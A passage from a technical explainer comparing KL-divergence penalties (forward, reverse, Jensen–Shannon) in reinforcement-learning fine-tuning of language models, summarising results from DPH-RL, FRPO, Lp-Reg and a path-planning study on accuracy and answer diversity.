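With forward KL, the fourth step amounts to supervised training on the stored answers. Those answers are all correct, so the policy moves toward the filtered target described earlier, not the whole reference model. However, a single stored answer gives the policy only one way to solve a question. The loss for that question would be lowest if the policy always gave that answer, so any variety has to be preserved by what the model learns across questions.

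In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write SQL database queries using questions from the Bird benchmark. It was then tested on Bird, mathematics and a second SQL benchmark called Spider. The table gives scores in percent. "One answer" is the model's most likely output, and k in the last column is 8, 16 or 64, depending on the benchmark. Neither GRPO nor DAPO had a KL penalty here.

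| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

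Reverse KL and forward KL were almost tied on the training benchmark. On unfamiliar tasks, DPH-RL lost much less performance, though its pass@16 on Spider still fell by seven to nine points. With a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, the Jensen–Shannon version of DPH-RL raised pass@16 on Bird from 79.8% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.8%. That test did not include reverse KL.

The second test trained two models on mathematics. The table averages seven mathematics benchmarks.

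| Training | Llama, one sample | Llama, pass@k | Qwen, one sample | Qwen, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 55.1 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 20.9 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 67.7 |
| Reverse KL | 20.1 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 21.3 | 54.4 | 41.4 | 70.4 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 22.1 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 70.7 |

No method improved the Llama model's accuracy much, and the main benefit of DPH-RL was avoiding the loss in pass@k. Every method raised pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reverse KL did not lower that model's pass@k relative to GRPO, and DPH-RL added another two to three points.

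A smaller experiment counted strategies directly, starting with a model that wrote SQL solutions in five recognizable styles and drawing 32 samples per question after training. With reverse KL, most outputs shared a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the range.

### Direction, replay or freedom on hard questions?

Unlike DPH-RL, the reverse KL runs penalize the policy on every question, including the hard ones, compute the penalty on the policy's own samples, correct or not, and follow the standard GRPO implementation. That implementation usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss. If these runs do the same, the label "reverse KL" is misleading.

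Runs with α-divergences give a better comparison because they keep DPH-RL's stored answers and its split. Moving from α = 0.2, which is near reverse KL, to forward KL raised pass@16 from 69.1% to 71.6% on Bird and from 80.1% to 85.7% on Spider. The same change raised pass@k on mathematics from 57.9% to 61.0%.

In mathematics, the α = 0.2 run had 9.5 of forward KL's 12.5-point advantage over the reverse KL baseline, so most of that gap probably comes from the design of DPH-RL. On Spider, the α = 0.2 run did no better than the baseline, so the design probably explains little of the gap there. The α = 0.2 and forward KL runs also differ in the strength of the penalty, not only in the shape of the divergence, because the same coefficient penalizes neglected answers more heavily as α approaches 1.

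The Jensen–Shannon runs help separate replay from the freedom on hard questions. With β at 0.01, the penalty was so weak that the split did most of the work. Pass@16 was then 68.1% on Bird, slightly below DAPO, and 80.8% on Spider, about four points above it. Raising β to 0.2 added roughly four points on Bird and three on Spider. Splitting the questions therefore seems to help on unfamiliar databases, and replay helps on both benchmarks. (Jensen–Shannon needs a large β because it pulls only weakly on a stored answer that has become rarer, at most about 0.12 times as hard as forward KL.)

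Another run used every question for both reward training and replay. Its pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird, above the starting model, and to 90.3% on Spider. But its single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. So leaving the hard questions out of replay improved accuracy but reduced diversity somewhat.

Replay was effective even when it covered only a small share of the data. When only questions with eight correct answers out of eight counted as mastered, they made up 8% of the data. With all eight answers stored for each of these questions, the policy scored 61.4% on Bird with one answer and 73.5% at pass@16. The experiments did not include a run that applied reverse KL, with the correct gradient, to the mastered questions only.

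### Where reverse KL did better

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports the opposite ranking on mathematics. Its method, FRPO, subtracts β times the sum of ln(π/π_ref) over the current and all later tokens from each token's advantage. This gives the reverse KL gradient for the whole answer, as does putting k1 in the reward.

FRPO adds the penalty after GRPO's normalization step, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If the penalty is added before this step and all the answers in a group are correct, the rewards differ only in the penalty. Normalization then scales those differences up to the size of ordinary reward differences, however small β is. Training collapsed in all three models when the penalty was added before normalization.

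The table gives pass@16, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO, no KL | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, KL in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

Every method that trained successfully beat the starting model, so these runs show no collapse at 16 samples. FRPO did best on the largest model, where it also kept entropy higher than the usual penalty in the loss did. The usual penalty did slightly better on the 4-billion-parameter model.

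The direct comparison of forward and reverse KL used only the smallest model. With the k3 estimate, reverse KL averaged 52.4% and forward KL 47.8%, although forward KL scored higher on the AIME 2025 competition problems. The paper's explanation for forward KL's lower average is that it keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

But this forward KL is quite different from DPH-RL's. It uses tokens from the current policy and has no stored answers to replay, so the two papers' results can both be right.

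### Protecting rare words

A penalty can also pull the policy toward a cleaned-up copy of itself. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the two led by other Huangs in earlier sections) noticed that GRPO gradually suppresses uncommon uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. An entropy bonus also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost", and performance collapsed even faster.

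Lp-Reg copies the next-token distribution of the policy π, deletes every token less than 2% as likely as the top one, and rescales the rest. It then adds a penalty of KL(copy‖π), which applies only to tokens that are among the least likely in the batch, survive the deletion and belong to an answer with a negative advantage.

A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with Lp-Reg, 57.4% with GRPO, and 50.4% with GRPO plus an entropy bonus. These scores show that exploration lasted long enough to be useful, but they don't measure whether the final answers were more varied.

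Forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL in this method. However, the copy gives deleted tokens zero probability, which makes exact reverse KL infinite, as it was for the filtered target. This test is therefore weak evidence about penalties toward an ordinary reference model.

The forward version doesn't single out rare tokens either. When the copy comes from the current policy, the divergence is −ln w, where w is the total probability of the surviving tokens. Lowering the divergence moves probability from deleted tokens to surviving ones, both common and rare. Lp-Reg may work largely by removing noise.

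### Reverse KL on a planning task

The clearest evidence that reverse KL can preserve diversity comes from a small planning problem. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. They measured diversity by counting the distinct correct paths among 100 samples with the same start and destination.

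Without a penalty, the policy reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and then kept losing diversity until it produced only one path for each pair. The proof covers plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise. Suppose two next steps are both correct and equally likely. Whichever one the policy samples becomes more likely, so the probabilities might move to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.4 and 0.6. Neither step gains on average, but the policy becomes less balanced either way.

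GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a group of all-correct answers causes no update. This kind of drift should stop once every answer is correct, although GRPO can still favor common answers while some are wrong.

With a reverse KL penalty, every step that the policy still uses has a final probability proportional to

**π_ref · exp(p/β)**

where p is the chance that the step leads to a valid path. Raising β increased the number of distinct paths and lowered training accuracy. The penalty also prevented the late decline in test accuracy that came with the loss of diversity, but it limited how much test accuracy could improve.

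The formula also shows why the starting model has to be reasonably capable. If that model gives the only correct step a probability of 0.0001 and β is 0.2, the trained policy takes that step only about 1.5% of the time. If the starting model already gives several good paths meaningful probability, the same penalty helps keep them available.

Q-learning with a check on each step preserved diversity without any KL penalty. It gives every valid next step the same value, so it doesn't favor one over the others. When the reward came only at the end of the path, however, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

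### The studies compared

| Study | Objective | Reference | How it estimates the divergence | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | reward with reverse KL | supervised model | penalty in the reward, on policy samples | summaries, instructions | less diverse than supervised tuning |
| Wang and colleagues, f-DPO | preference loss from several divergences | supervised model | probability ratios on fixed answer pairs | chat, film reviews | forward KL most diverse, least accurate |
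| *The Choice of Divergence* | reward on hard questions, forward KL or Jensen–Shannon on mastered ones | starting model's correct answers | stored reference samples | SQL, mathematics | less forgetting and higher pass@k than GRPO |
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | reward with reverse KL | starting model | k1 in the advantage, including later tokens | mathematics | reverse KL beat forward KL on the smallest model |
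| Huang and colleagues | reward with forward KL on selected tokens | filtered copy of the policy | full next-token distributions | mathematics | higher accuracy than with reverse KL |
| Wang and colleagues, planning | reward with reverse KL | supervised model | log-ratio at each sampled token | path finding | more distinct paths, lower training accuracy |

### Why training can miss the exact optimum

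If two answers have the same reward, the exact optimum under either direction of KL keeps their relative odds from the reference model, unless a method such as MARA changes the rewards. The experiments still found differences, partly because training usually stops well short of the optimum.

When training stops short of the optimum, the outcome depends on how the objective ranks imperfect policies. Dymetman gives an example in which the reference model assigns three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps those proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Their reverse KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the lopsided policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. At a β of 0.001, an accuracy gain of less than a tenth of a percentage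 point would offset the same loss of balance.

A policy that has already narrowed also gets little help in recovering. In the earlier example with two correct answers, training on reward alone moved their odds from 39 to 1 to about 460 to 1. With β at 0.001, a reverse KL penalty then favors the rare answer by only

**0.001 · ln(460/39) ≈ 0.0025**

while a correct answer earns 1. The policy now gives the rare answer about 0.2% of the time, so fewer than one group of eight samples in 50 contains it. Any penalty that uses only the policy's own samples has this problem, whichever direction of KL it follows. Samples from the reference model would include the rare answer 1% of the time however narrow the policy became, which may be why DPH-RL kept solutions that the other runs lost.
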